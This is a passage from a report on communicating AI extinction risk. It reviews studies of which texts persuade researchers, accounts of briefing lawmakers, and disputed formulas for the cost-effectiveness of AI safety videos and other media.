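Field then randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, each of which took less than five minutes. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth served as a baseline. It was a *Wired* news story about preventing the misuse of AI and did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same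 nine statements about AI before and after reading.

Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing. Across the texts, agreement that people overstate the risks fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Readers of Aschenbrenner's story and of the *Wired* article responded similarly.

Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text will not shift. That fits the Harvard event, where none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed all but a large difference. With so few people and only five minutes of reading, it doesn't show that researchers can't be persuaded.

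Participants' written objections may be more useful to a writer than the averages. Two objected to extending a trend line into the future, and one compared it to predictions based on the number of transistors on a chip. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others thought the real danger was companies using AI unethically, or slow damage to society.

In an earlier pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI safety, three and a half hours of material in all, to about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading AI conferences. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

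Participants' favourite was the start of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. It was followed by a talk by Vael Gates on what AI researchers think about the future of AI, and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to his fellow language researchers. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard came seventh and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular among people already concerned about AI risk and Gates and Burns thought highly of them. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

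The ranking is less certain than it looks. On a seven-point scale, participants gave Steinhardt's posts 5.7 for likeability and Gates's talk 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone received the material in the same order, so an early text may have affected reactions to later ones. Participants could also see the authors' names, so they may have been rating a respected colleague as much as an argument. Russell's essay ranked in the middle of these eight but first among Field's four, which suggests that a text's rank also depends on what it is compared with.

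The ratings also don't measure persuasion. A commenter on Gates's forum post pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won, and that Steinhardt's posts discuss the risk only briefly. Carlsmith, who argues directly for the most disputed claim, came last. Researchers may simply have preferred the texts that made the most modest claims. To find out, Gates and Burns would have had to ask participants how much each text changed their minds.

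The best text to send a researcher depends on the purpose. Steinhardt's posts might begin a conversation with someone who dislikes speculation, but they don't explain why anyone fears extinction. A technical report such as METR's on the Hugging Face attack may now serve both purposes better, because it describes what real systems did. Writers had few such cases to cite in 2022, so researchers' objection to speculation may be easier to answer now, although both studies collected researchers' responses before the attack.

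### What legislators want from a briefing

Politicians rarely have time to compare eight texts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Fifty-two per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. But 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

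Many of these officials therefore lacked both knowledge and a reason to learn. A county councillor who must decide whether to approve a data centre will probably read a two-page briefing on data centres that week, but might have ignored it a year earlier. The officials mostly expected harms close to everyday government, such as more surveillance (83 per cent) and misinformation (69 per cent).

Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. ChatGPT came out in between, and Hatz and colleagues think it may explain much of the change, though they can't rule out other influences. These are local officials' views from three years ago, so they are a poor guide to what a senator or minister thinks now.

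First-hand accounts of briefings give more detail, but most come from advocates judging their own work. The fullest are by Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings held between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

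Many parliamentarians valued her 45-minute meetings because they had nobody else to ask, and they liked being able to ask "silly questions". An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff. She recommends writing again when a politician doesn't reply, since the reason is usually a full inbox.

She keeps technical detail to a minimum because politicians have to explain their position to colleagues, constituents and journalists, and an argument they can't repeat is of little use to them. She says, for example, that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a system on data instead of writing its abilities into it line by line. Researchers need more detail, and a minister's adviser may also want METR's full report, but the minister may need just one accurate sentence from it.

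García Martínez also avoids relying on her own authority, because when she says that AI could cause extinction, listeners ask why they should believe a campaigner. Instead, she shows them the 2023 extinction statement and the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. When someone suggests that the companies are exaggerating to attract investors, she points to signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

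This quickly shows a busy person that the worry is respectable, but not that it is correct. A politician persuaded by a list of names may change their mind on seeing another list. Since 43 per cent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, an honest briefing should include this disagreement among experts. That would also prepare the politician for hostile interviews.

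Politicians also want to know whether their constituents care. García Martínez brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll commissioned with ControlAI in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Polls like this measure whether people agree, not how much they care, and few voters put AI among their main concerns. Emails from constituents are a better sign that someone cares enough to act, even if a campaign wrote the draft.

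### Trust and a concrete proposal

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask for something practical and pointed out that awareness alone would not tell anyone how to act. She now mentions possible next steps much earlier.

This complaint fits research on fear appeals, since a single backbencher has little control over superintelligence. But backbenchers can ask a minister a question, speak in a debate, host an event or introduce a colleague. A proposal also needs room for compromise. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts are essential and to give way on the rest.

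She thinks trust comes more from competence than from confidence. Everyone who visits Parliament sounds sure of themselves, so an adviser gains more by saying how certain a claim is and admitting when a question is outside their expertise. She also warns against changing the message to suit each party, because colleagues compare notes. In her experience, a politician's background, such as having studied computing or worked on an environmental treaty, predicts the questions they will ask better than their party does.

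Small courtesies matter too. At one short meeting that was already running late, an MP offered to fetch coffee. García Martínez declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted, explaining afterwards that people who only have time for their own talking points look like salespeople.

Company staff also give briefings, with far greater resources. García Martínez cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Congressman Andrew Garbarino said such meetings help his committee identify risks and make sure Congress is "asking the right questions". Companies can tell a committee things about their models that no outsider knows, but they also have an interest in which questions it asks.

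### What the supporters add up to

García Martínez counts politicians' actions rather than their compliments, since politicians are usually polite. The action that matters most to her is public support for ControlAI's statement, which one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians gave. Staff and MPs had told her at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Their mistake shows that a few insiders' confident predictions are weak evidence about what politicians will do.

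ControlAI has had a similar result in Canada. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that the organisation briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers for at least half an hour each, and that more than 40 now publicly support a Canadian version of the statement. That is about 30 per cent, if all the supporters attended a briefing. The similarity is encouraging, but in both countries ControlAI itself asked lawmakers for their support and counted those who gave it.

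The rate in Britain may have risen. The May 2026 assessment by lgonza found that about half of previously uncommitted politicians signed after a meeting. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. Signing also became less risky as the list grew. She acknowledges that deepfakes and faster progress in AI were drawing politicians' attention at the same time, so the briefings alone don't explain the signatures.

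ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings without much extra work. It wants to reach every parliamentarian eventually, so it could invite a randomly chosen half first and compare the two halves before inviting the rest. The comparison would have to include those who decline, because people who accept are probably more sympathetic. Supporters who talk to colleagues in the other half would make the briefings look less effective than they are, but the result would still be better evidence than a count of signatures.

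Some activity has gone beyond signatures. In a report on ControlAI's work in 2025, Andrea Miotti credits it with the two Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which he and a colleague testified. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with US congressional offices of both parties. A draft saves a small staff weeks of work and forces the campaigners to say exactly what they want to prohibit.

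On 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Britain to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Downing Street to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed ControlAI's milder statement, so a large group was evidently willing to support a much stronger request, though the two sets of supporters may not be the same people. But their request did not persuade the government, and winning over another 30 backbenchers might not have changed its answer.

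Events can get politicians' attention faster than briefings. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a rush of proposals in Washington in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". That is one person's impression, but García Martínez's account of how little parliamentarians knew makes it believable.

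The newspaper reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass a law. Earlier working groups and committees had produced road maps and basic proposals, but the midterm elections left little time. Even so, a politician who wants to act that week needs a proposal ready and someone to call. Patient briefings may be most useful at such moments, and a count of supporters from the month before would not show how useful they were.

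### How people come to work on AI safety

Ishual was a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group before he began lobbying Canadian politicians. Technical researchers have sometimes told García Martínez that their training makes them unsuited to such work. She disagrees and says colleagues with scientific backgrounds do it very well. A possible recruit may already accept that the risk is serious but not know that jobs like Ishual's exist.

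Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022 suggest what else researchers need. Fifty-five of them said whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 would first have to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the share interested among all 97 was probably lower.

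When Gates contacted participants again five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work because of it. These rates are high for one conversation, but participants were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no control group. Still, an interviewer can answer the particular objection stopping someone, which a video cannot.

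People usually need more than one prompt to change career, because they have to believe the problem is real, think they could help, find a suitable role, and be able to afford the move. A film may convince someone that the problem is real, and a course may convince them that they could help, but they may learn of a suitable vacancy only through a friend. Timing also matters, since a student who is convinced at 19 may have to finish a degree first, and someone with a mortgage may wait until a grant comes through.

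Organisations such as 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and MATS (which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers) can ask new entrants what brought them in. The answers are useful, but they depend heavily on the question. Suppose a physics student sees a video about AI risk at 19, reads a friend's copy of a book at 21, takes a course at 22 and hears about a job from another student on the course. If an organisation asks her how she first heard of AI risk, she will name the video. If it asks what influenced her most, she may name the course, because it lasted for weeks and she remembers the people. In either case, she may not mention a newsletter that she skimmed every Friday for three years.

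Surveys of this kind have three other weaknesses. Like the praise for Robert Miles's videos, they leave out everyone who saw the same videos and did something else. They reflect the media of several years ago, since someone who started work in 2024 can't have been inspired to do so by a channel that began in 2025. And each organisation mostly hears from its own users. All of BlueDot Impact's graduates have taken a course, so a survey of them is bound to make courses look important.

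The size of the original audience also matters. Suppose that out of 100 safety researchers, 30 credit a video seen by three million people and ten credit a course taken by 1,000. The video produced three times as many researchers, but only one per 100,000 viewers, compared with one per 100 students for the course. The students were probably already interested when they enrolled, perhaps because of the video.

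A course provider could improve on this by giving students a list of sources on the first day, asking them to tick the ones they had already seen and add rough dates, then repeating the survey two years later. The second survey would show which students had found work in the field, and comparing the two would show which sources people forget.

| Audience | Question it asks | Evidence it accepts | Formats that have reached it |
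|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Is this a real problem in systems like the ones I work on? | Experiments and technical arguments, preferably from other AI researchers | Short technical texts, recorded talks, one-to-one interviews |
| Policymakers | Do my constituents care, and what can I do about it? | Statements by recognised experts, polls, press coverage, constituents' letters, warnings from insiders | Briefings of 30 to 45 minutes, hearings, draft bills |
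| Possible recruits | Could I help, and is there a job or research problem that suits me? | Specific open problems, examples in current systems, people who have made the same move | Videos, courses and personal conversations, mostly by recruits' own account |

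## Measuring cost and effect across formats

A course that turns one student in 100 into a safety researcher can be worse value than a video that does the same for one viewer in 100,000. If the video costs 2 cents per view, roughly the rate for AI in Context's first video, it produces a researcher for $2,000. To match that, the course would have to cost no more than $20 per student. Nobody knows how many researchers a video produces, so donors tend to count something easier to measure, such as the time people spend watching.

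In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin used viewing time to compare AI safety channels on YouTube. They took inspiration from GiveWell, which recommends global health charities according to how much good they do per dollar. They started with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get, and planned to add podcasts, books and articles later.

### Weighting a minute of viewing

The two men multiply the time people spend watching by three weights, then divide by cost:

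Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

| Factor | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Share watched | Average portion of the video that people watch | 33%, unless the creator supplied viewing data |
| Audience quality | Importance of the average viewer, where a person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1 | 1 to 10 |
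| Fidelity | Value of a minute compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment of message | Closeness to the message the evaluator most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |
| Cost | Spending plus the creator's unpaid time, minus income from adverts and sponsors | – |

An audience consisting only of the US president might have a quality score of a billion. Fidelity in this formula includes both whether a message arrives intact and how important it is. Importance overlaps with alignment, so an evaluator could easily reward the same message twice. Alignment explicitly depends on the evaluator's values. For example, someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give a video calling for a pause an alignment score of 0.5.

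A hypothetical ten-minute video costs $20,000 and gets a million views. If people watch a third of it on average, it receives about 3.3 million viewer-minutes. Weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.5 for alignment multiply to 1, so the video scores about 167 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar. An evaluator who agreed fully with its message would set the alignment weight to 1, which would double the score.

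Abramovitch and Austin found that good channels achieved roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The best performers were well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and two channels that earn money, Drew Spartz's Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution. Earning money raises a channel's score because revenue is subtracted from costs. Abramovitch put Cognitive Revolution's costs at $750,000 over two years and its revenue at $500,000, so dividing by the remaining $250,000 tripled its score. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, which he admits somewhat breaks his formula.

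For comparison, he estimated what a dollar of attention costs elsewhere.

| Use of the money | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Weights applied |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300 | All three |
| Paying people the average world income, about $6 an hour, to watch | 10 | None |
| Promoting existing videos with YouTube adverts | 8 | None |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advert | 24 | Audience only (× 3) |

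The channels seem to beat YouTube adverts by a factor of 20 or more, but part of that gap comes from the weights. Abramovitch gave every channel an audience weight of at least 2, partly because people with internet access and free time are better off than the world average, but people who see YouTube adverts have both too. An audience weight of 4, which he gave Rational Animations, would raise the adverts' figure from 8 to 32, before any deduction for fidelity. But his benchmarks leave out the cost of making the video or advert. The channels probably still beat the adverts, though by much less.

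The figures are also averages of past spending by channels people had heard of, yet Mox used such an average to promote its fellowship for new creators. Jamie Harris, a commenter, noted that judging the whole approach requires including the channels that collapsed or never found an audience. Abramovitch would prefer to know what an additional dollar would achieve.

### Robert Miles at 32 or 479

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes. To estimate the cost, he found about $300,000 in grants over three years and assumed that Miles had needed $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total. That gives about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting.

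Miles replied with his own statistics, which showed that viewers had watched his videos for 773,130 hours, or 46.4 million minutes. If Abramovitch had the views and lengths right, people watched about 48 per cent of each video, well above the assumed 33 per cent. Miles also ran Abramovitch's script on the many videos he had appeared in on Computerphile, a computer science channel, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. As far as he could establish with an AI research tool, his grants totalled only about $300,000.

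| Viewing time included | Minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own channel, first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Own channel, YouTube's record | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| With Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |
| With Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest, and neither is simply wrong. Austin Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to cover income Miles gave up while funding himself. Another commenter added that some of the grants had paid for other projects, which would make the videos cheaper still. But Computerphile supplied an audience and presumably paid for its own filming, a cost neither total includes.

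The right figures depend on who is asking. A donor who wants to know what the grants achieved should leave out the videos Miles made before he had any funding. That leaves 121.2 million minutes, or about 404 per dollar at a cost of $300,000. Someone deciding whether to become a full-time YouTuber needs to count their lost salary, so the figure of 144 minutes per dollar is closer to what they want.

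The audience weight makes a further difference. Abramovitch gave Miles 12, three times as much as Rational Animations. He says an informal poll in which everyone he asked mentioned Miles first led him to create the audience factor. He later commented that about 46 of the 50 people he asked were at Mox or at a San Francisco social event, Taco Tuesday, and the other four were acquaintances in AI safety. He concedes that this biased the poll towards San Francisco and the AI safety community. Other groups, such as civil servants in London, might have mentioned Miles less often.

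He had other reasons for a high weight. World income per person is about $12,000 a year and American income per person is about $86,000, so on income alone an average American would get a weight of 7. Miles's viewers, many of whom came from Computerphile, are also unusually technical. Michaël Trazzi objected that people remember Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Abramovitch replied that the weight should perhaps be far higher.

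Abramovitch used the three viewers who credited Miles with their careers to set the value of the audience. Those viewers are evidence of what the videos did, so his inputs already included the effect he wanted to predict. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition. If his alignment is also 1, an audience weight of 12 turns 32 viewer-minutes per dollar into about 380 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and 479 into about 5,700.

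### Trazzi's clips at 18 or 389

Trazzi's TikTok clips scored 18 in the first version of the study. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewing time but received only view counts, so he estimated the minutes watched by multiplying views by an average clip length and a guess at the share of each clip that people watched. Trazzi said this estimate was too low by an order of magnitude. He also put the cost at $8,000, for four weeks of work at $2,000 a week, rather than the $24,000 Abramovitch had used. With both corrections, he calculated a score of 389.

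The lower cost accounts for a factor of three in that change, and the viewing time for about seven. Abramovitch accepted corrections to data in general but stood by his treatment of cost. Trazzi had been posting clips for 13 weeks, so Abramovitch thought the true cost was $26,000, whether or not a grant covered all of it. Otherwise, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. At $26,000, the figure of 389 falls to about 120. The dispute would be easier to settle if Trazzi's minutes and costs clearly covered the same weeks.

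The 389 figure probably isn't quality-adjusted, although Trazzi labels it that way. The study's original figures imply about 5.2 million views. If the 389 included the weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch gave the clips, the average view would have lasted about six minutes, but none of Trazzi's ten most popular clips is longer than four minutes. Without the weight, the average view lasted about 36 seconds, which is believable.

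The weight therefore matters as much as the data. A weight of 0.1 reduces the 389 to 39. Trazzi argued for a weight of 1, partly because 88 per cent of his TikTok audience is over 25 and more than half lives in rich countries. He had first argued for 2, having given the clips a fidelity of 0.9. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve a figure that high, since most viewers are idly scrolling. In the same exchange of comments, Trazzi noticed that Abramovitch had given Cognitive Revolution's long interviews only 0.5, so he halved his own fidelity figure to 0.45, which halved the clips' score.

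### Minutes per dollar in other formats

Several people have applied the same arithmetic to other material. None of the figures below includes a weight for quality.

| Material | Minutes per dollar | Source of the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context's AI 2027 video | About 525 | YouTube's record |
| Robert Miles's videos | 32–479 | YouTube's record and estimates |
| Articles placed by the Existential Risk Observatory | 254 | Mostly circulation, multiplied by assumed reading times |
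| The short film *Writing Doom* | 228 | Views, assuming people watched a third |
| Trazzi's clips | 120–389 | His own statistics |

Miles's result varies more with the accounting than the other formats differ from one another, so this does not show that long videos are the best format. The figure for *Writing Doom* comes from a commenter who guessed that a $20,000 prize had covered the film's costs. The Observatory assumed that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one.

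The Observatory's numbers also imply that it persuades people for far less than persuasion usually costs. If each of its roughly 8 million supposed readers spent one to two minutes reading, a return of 254 minutes per dollar implies a total cost of about $30,000 to $65,000, or 2 to 4 cents for each of the 1.8 million people it thinks it converted. Researchers who compared AI chatbots with ordinary American campaign methods estimated that the ordinary methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter. Voters have loyalties and hear from both sides, so changing their minds should be harder than introducing someone to a new risk. But it is unlikely to be 3,000 times harder, so most of the 8 million probably never read the articles.

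### Two minutes or an hour

Even perfect data would not settle how much a second minute with the same person is worth. Jeff Kaufman compares 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction with 4 million watching for an hour. The totals are 200 million and 240 million minutes, so the hour is better if every minute counts equally.

The result depends on how many two-minute viewings one viewer's hour is worth. Since the short video reaches 25 times as many people, the two options are equal if the answer is 25. Counting minutes equally makes it 30. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested taking the logarithm of each person's viewing time, so that every doubling adds the same amount. An hour is then worth about six two-minute viewings, and the short video wins easily. (A plain logarithm gives a one-minute viewing no value at all. Adding one to the minutes first avoids this, and makes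 an hour worth about four.)

Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's choice but said he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings over 100 million two-minute ones. That implies an hour-long viewing is worth at least 17 to 20 two-minute viewings. He considers this close enough to proportional for a first estimate, but it isn't close enough in Kaufman's example, where any value below 25 reverses the result.

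A logarithm of viewing time suits awareness, since someone can learn in two minutes that serious people fear extinction from AI. A career change probably follows a different curve. The first two minutes may do nothing, and the tenth hour may matter more than the second hour because the viewer then sees how they could help. A formula that uses one curve for both aims will favour one of them.

YouTube's data give total viewing time but not how that time is spread across people, so nobody can use them to apply either curve properly. Ten hours could be ten people watching one video each or one enthusiast watching the whole channel. As a rough remedy, Dickens proposed that if a channel usually gets 10,000 views per video and one video gets 100,000, an evaluator could treat the extra 90,000 as new people. Creators can also see how many views come from subscribers and give those less credit.

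He also ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the study's original data. For the last column, he divided each channel's views and minutes by the average channel's figures, then took the geometric mean of the two results.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
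| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips rank first by a wide margin on views but fifth on the combined measure. The study found short-form video to be poor value because it counted minutes, as Kaufman had already pointed out. Dickens's first column has the opposite bias, because it counts a three-second glance at a clip the same as an hour with a podcast.

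The original data also contained errors that affect how channels rank in this table. The Future of Life Institute's figure used all 17 million views on its channel, including those for very popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted only about 1 million for the podcast itself, which would cut its views per dollar from 35 to 2. He also doubted that people watch a third of a podcast, since viewers of his own most popular ones watch 12 per cent on average.

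Views per dollar also depends on when the views are counted. AI in Context's 36 views per dollar, at a cost of $126,000, implies about 4.5 million views in September 2025. By December the video had nearly twice as many, at almost no extra cost. Liron, who hosts Doom Debates, objected that young channels invest in growth and so look worst at the start. Abramovitch preferred to measure only past results, because every creator could make a case for future growth.

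### What advertisers pay

Spartz responded to the case for short-form video by arguing that advertising rates show how much influence a creator has, because advertisers pay for influence over an audience. Creators of short clips struggle to earn anything from adverts or sponsors, and he doubts they could persuade viewers to join an online group, let alone a protest.

He reported that YouTube adverts earn about $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long-form video, and that sponsors usually pay 5 to 10 times as much. A short-form view earns 10 to 100 times less from both adverts and sponsors. He therefore thinks a sponsor would probably sell more through a long video with a million views than through a clip with 100 million.

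The range he gives is too wide to show which option has more influence in Kaufman's example. If a short-form view has between a tenth and a hundredth of the influence of a long-form one, then 100 million short views equal between 1 million and 10 million long ones, and Kaufman's alternative is 4 million. The rates also leave open whether short clips are worse per minute. A 30-second clip is a twentieth as long as a ten-minute video, so paying a tenth as much for it means paying twice as much per minute, while paying a hundredth as much means paying a fifth as much per minute.

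Spartz's income suggests diminishing returns among longer videos. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one about $4, so a video four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. He attributes the difference to the number of adverts YouTube shows, so the rate depends on the platform's rules as well as on the audience's attention.

Advertising rates also measure the wrong kind of influence for some purposes, because they rise with viewers' spending power and with how easily a company can sell to them. Advertisers and AI safety organisations sometimes want the same audience. A trading firm, for example, may pay a great deal to reach mathematics students whom a safety organisation also wants to recruit. But most advertisers would pay little to reach a parliamentary researcher on a modest salary, who could matter a lot to a campaign. Trazzi reported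 that adverts on his YouTube channel sell for $14.80 per thousand views, which he uses as evidence of a good audience. This rate shows that advertisers value his viewers, but not whether those viewers are the people best placed to reduce the risk.

Trazzi suspected that some podcasts had paid for promotion to inflate their view counts, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25 per cent, which he considered 20 to 40 times too low for an ordinary video. Chen and Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with paying for distribution as long as evaluators include the cost. Nanda would be surprised if adverts reached equally good viewers, since those people hadn't chosen the video. Chen agreed, but thought adverts might work better when the goal is to reach people who have never heard of AI safety.

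### Counting actions instead of minutes

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi kept the three weights but dropped viewing time. His revised formula is:

Quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment × successful actions per view × neglectedness × originality

Neglectedness is high when a video fills a gap, such as a missing step between watching a first clip and starting a career in AI safety. Originality is higher when a video presents new ideas instead of retelling a familiar one.

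Views multiplied by actions per view is the number of actions. For the Siliconversations video, 80,000 views at 2.5 emails per 100 views gives the 2,000 emails that Trazzi started from. His formula therefore counts actions and weights them, and an evaluator who has the number of emails can ignore the number of views. The formula works well for videos with a call to action, but it gives zero to any video without one, however much viewers learn from it. It also treats an email and a new career as one action each.

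The formula leaves out cost, so a donor would still have to divide the score by it. Trazzi also gives no scale for neglectedness or originality, and the two overlap, since a film unlike any other is likely to fill a gap. Each additional guess makes the product less certain. If an evaluator can judge each of six factors only to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If all six errors are in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 64.

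Trazzi's suggestion to compare videos only with others of the same kind avoids some of this. Two short clips for the same audience have similar weights, which mostly cancel out when an evaluator divides one score by the other. The evaluator is then mainly comparing costs and results, which are easier to check.

### From exposure to behaviour

A commenter named Lucia thought the original study focused on consumption and included too little about what changes afterwards. She outlined a sequence from money spent to reach, knowledge, attitudes, behaviour and finally lower risk. Each step is harder to measure than the one before it.

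| Rung | What an evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Did the material reach new people, and for how long? | Unique viewers, minutes, attendance |
| Understanding | Can they explain the main point correctly? | A short test, preferably repeated after some weeks |
| Attitude | Do they find the risk more likely or more important? | The same questions for people who saw the material and people who didn't |
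| Behaviour | Did they do something they would not have done otherwise? | Emails, donations, sign-ups or new jobs, compared with a control group |

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, video was clearly better than text at convincing people that an event had happened, but its advantage was much smaller in changing their attitudes. Effects on attitudes may not predict effects on behaviour either. In two recent experiments, AI chatbots tried to persuade nearly 15,000 people. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes, but they found no evidence that it helped to change behaviour. A campaign that uses an opinion survey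 to choose its message may therefore miss the one that would get more people to sign a petition.

Evaluations from 2026 have mostly examined one higher-level outcome at a time, such as attitudes or behaviour. The dial tests by Engagious picked up early signs of attitudes, and the Harvard survey asked about them directly. The assessment by lgonza started with behaviour, in the form of supporters' emails, and also estimated how many parliamentary signatures those emails had won, which few campaigns can do.

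Understanding, the step between exposure and attitude, has received the least attention. A third-year economics student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to study how viewing figures relate to understanding. The student planned to hold eight watch parties of ten people each and observe what attendees understood and wanted to learn next. Three trained raters would also score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, using criteria that four experts had checked.

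The project could show whether a video with a high click rate also leaves people better informed. But eighty volunteers in Berkeley are a small and unusual group, and people who agree to attend a 90-minute session will pay more attention than people watching at home. Eight sessions also can't cover 50 videos, so the raters would have only transcripts and comments for most of them. Knowing whether comments can substitute for a test would still be useful, because comments are free to collect.

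Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, argued that YouTube yields no data on learning and that better formats exist. In his AI workshop, participants say at the start and end how important the AI revolution is. The share comparing it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10 to about 40 per cent, and the share comparing it to the internet falls from about 20 per cent to almost none. There was no control group, and the question measures attitude more than understanding. His stronger example is an interactive video that teaches resuscitation. He says its users did 29 per cent better six months later than people trained face to face. Nobody seems to have tested material about AI risk in this way, by measuring skill after a long delay.

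Formats differ a great deal in how much of this information they produce without extra effort.

| Format | Exposure | Understanding and attitude | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clip | Views, point at which people leave | Comments | Follows, few clicks |
| Long video | Views, watch time, share from subscribers | Comments | Clicks on a link specific to the video |
| Online article or newsletter | Visits or opens, rough reading time | Comments, replies | Clicks, sign-ups |
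| Printed book | Sales | Reviews | Almost nothing |
| Podcast | Downloads, listening time on some apps | Messages to the host | Visits to an address read out on air |
| Talk or workshop | Attendance | Questions, polls at the start and end | Sign-ups on the day |
| Course | Enrolment, completion | Exercises, discussions | Later work, if the provider asks |
| Quiz or chatbot | Visits, length of use | Answers, questions people ask | Clicks, petitions |

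Organisers of courses and workshops can survey every participant, but publishers don't learn who read their books. This is partly why courses and workshops look well evaluated and books look unproven. A funder who supports only formats that produce good data will therefore favour small, structured ones, whatever their merits.

The creator of a long video can fill some of the gaps by paying for a test. Noah Wilson's Prolific participants cost about $1.57 each for three minutes. At that rate, it would cost roughly $10,000 to have 600 people watch either a half-hour video or an unrelated one and then answer questions, which is about a sixteenth of what AI in Context spent on its first video.

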